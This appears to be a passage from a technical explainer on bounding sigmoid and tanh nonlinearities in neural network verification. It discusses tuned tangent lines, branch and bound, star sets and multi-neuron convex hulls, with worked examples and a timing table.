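*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, by König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), adjusts only two numbers for the whole network: a starting position for the tangent points, and a factor by which the program repeatedly multiplies that position until the line becomes valid. A general-purpose tool called SMAC runs 150 trials for each image, using a statistical model of the output bounds from earlier trials to choose the next pair of values.

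König and colleagues report that this improved the average output bound by 25%, averaged over 16 combinations of network and perturbation size. One combination improved by 184%, and the median improvement is 12%. These percentages divide each improvement by the new bound instead of the old one. In the 184% case, the bound rose from −15.611 to −5.506, which is an improvement of 65% relative to the old bound. Measured against the old bounds, the average improvement is about 15%.

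Few of these improvements led to a new proof, because a property counts as proved only when its lower bound is above zero, and many of the bounds remained far below zero. The number of proofs rose from 252 to 260 out of 1,600. The search ran 150 trials per image, or 240,000 in total, which is 30,000 for each additional proof. König and colleagues don't report running times.

The experiment still suggests that the usual tuning can be improved. The baseline for the sigmoid networks already included α-CROWN's tuning, but two shared numbers often gave tighter bounds. The tanh baseline had no tuning, so the gains on those networks can't show whether the search is better than gradient descent.

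### Splitting the interval

When tuning isn't enough, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, which is called branch and bound. For tanh(x) − 0.2x on [0, 2], the midpoint tangent gives a bound of 0.782. If the verifier splits the interval at 1 and uses the midpoint tangent on each half, the larger bound is 0.655. With four equal pieces it is 0.618, still above the 0.606 that the tuned line gives without any split.

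Splitting can tighten the bounds more than tuning can in larger networks, because it shrinks the convex hull itself. But it also multiplies the number of cases. Splitting 20 neurons once each can produce more than a million, so the verifier has to choose its splits carefully and prove as many cases as possible early.

Chevalier and colleagues describe GenBaB, a 2024 framework that applies branch and bound to sigmoid, tanh, GELU, sine and products of two variables. It calculates good splitting points in advance and uses adjustable lines for GELU, sine and products, but they say its lines for the pieces of a sigmoid are fixed. Their own method covers only the first round of bounds, before any splitting, so the two methods could be combined. Tighter initial bounds can remove whole branches from the later search.

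### More lines for each neuron

Star sets keep more constraints than back-substitution does, but they need a solver. Choi and colleagues extended them to sigmoid and tanh, using three lines where the curve bends one way and four where the interval contains zero. Their original method solves two linear programs to find each pre-activation interval. They also tested relaxed versions that find the intervals by back-substitution with two lines but can still use the additional lines when checking the final property.

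The table gives the time in seconds to verify 100 digit images at a perturbation size of 0.01. The small, medium and large tanh networks have 200, 900 and 1,600 hidden neurons. A dash means the method exceeded the five-hour limit.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four lines, intervals by linear programs | 1,960 | – | – |
| Two lines, intervals by linear programs | 2,313 | – | – |
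| Up to four lines, intervals by back-substitution | 26.4 | 369 | 2,490 |
| Two lines, intervals by back-substitution | 13.4 | 215 | 1,453 |
| DeepPoly | 7.2 | 75 | 243 |

The two rows with two lines compare a linear program with back-substitution when each neuron has only one line on each side. The linear program took 173 times as long on the small network and, as theory predicts, verified at most one more image on the digit networks.

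With up to four lines, the linear programs use information that back-substitution discards. They verified up to 17% more images than the relaxed four-line version on digits, but at most 1% more on CIFAR-10. They took tens of times as long on the small networks, and the method reached its time limit on larger ones.

The relaxed four-line version verified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly. In the table it took roughly 4 to 10 times as long, although differences between the two programs may account for part of that. Some of the gain probably comes from DeepPoly's poor choice of lines on intervals that contain zero. On [−1, 1], its two parallel lines around tanh enclose an area of 1.37, compared with 0.22 for the least-area pair. In the small worked network, switching to the least-area pair lowered the bound from 0.212 to 0.152, and using four lines lowered it slightly further, to 0.147. Choi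 and colleagues did not test their four lines against a verifier with least-area or tuned pairs.

### Several neurons at once

Adding more lines around individual neurons cannot lower the bound for that network below 0.128, the limit set by the neurons' separate convex hulls. The true maximum is 0.122. The gap comes from treating the two neurons separately, even though the same inputs determine both.

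A multi-neuron enclosure describes the inputs and outputs of several neurons together. For the two tanh neurons, this means enclosing all the points

(z₁, z₂, tanh(z₁), tanh(z₂))

that the network can produce. The largest value of a linear expression on a set is also its largest value on the set's convex hull, so the exact joint hull gives the true maximum, 0.122.

The joint hull is useful only if the verifier has some constraint on how z₁ and z₂ vary together. In this network, the pair (z₁, z₂) lies in a parallelogram because z₁ and z₂ are combinations of the same two inputs. If the verifier keeps only the ranges [−1, 1] for z₁ and [−0.5, 0.5] for z₂, it has to allow every combination of values in those ranges. The joint hull is then the product of the two separate hulls and adds no new constraint. A multi-neuron method therefore needs some constraints that link z₁ and z₂, such as limits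 on z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, before it builds the hull.

These links also account for the extra computation. A layer with 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows much faster. Each group needs a region in twice as many dimensions as it has neurons, and the verifier must calculate the region's flat faces and include them in its optimisation problem. Practical methods use a looser hull with fewer faces and apply it only to selected groups.

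The extra constraints are also hard to combine with fast slope tuning. A face of the joint hull limits a combination of several outputs, so it does not give back-substitution a separate line to insert for each neuron. Kern and colleagues cite a method for constructing multi-neuron hulls and note that it does not support slope optimisation. For the worked network, tuning two lines takes the bound from 0.152 to 0.128, and a joint hull could remove only the remaining gap of 0.006. A joint hull may help much more in a network where many neurons depend strongly on the same inputs, because such small gaps can add up across a layer and widen the intervals in the next one.
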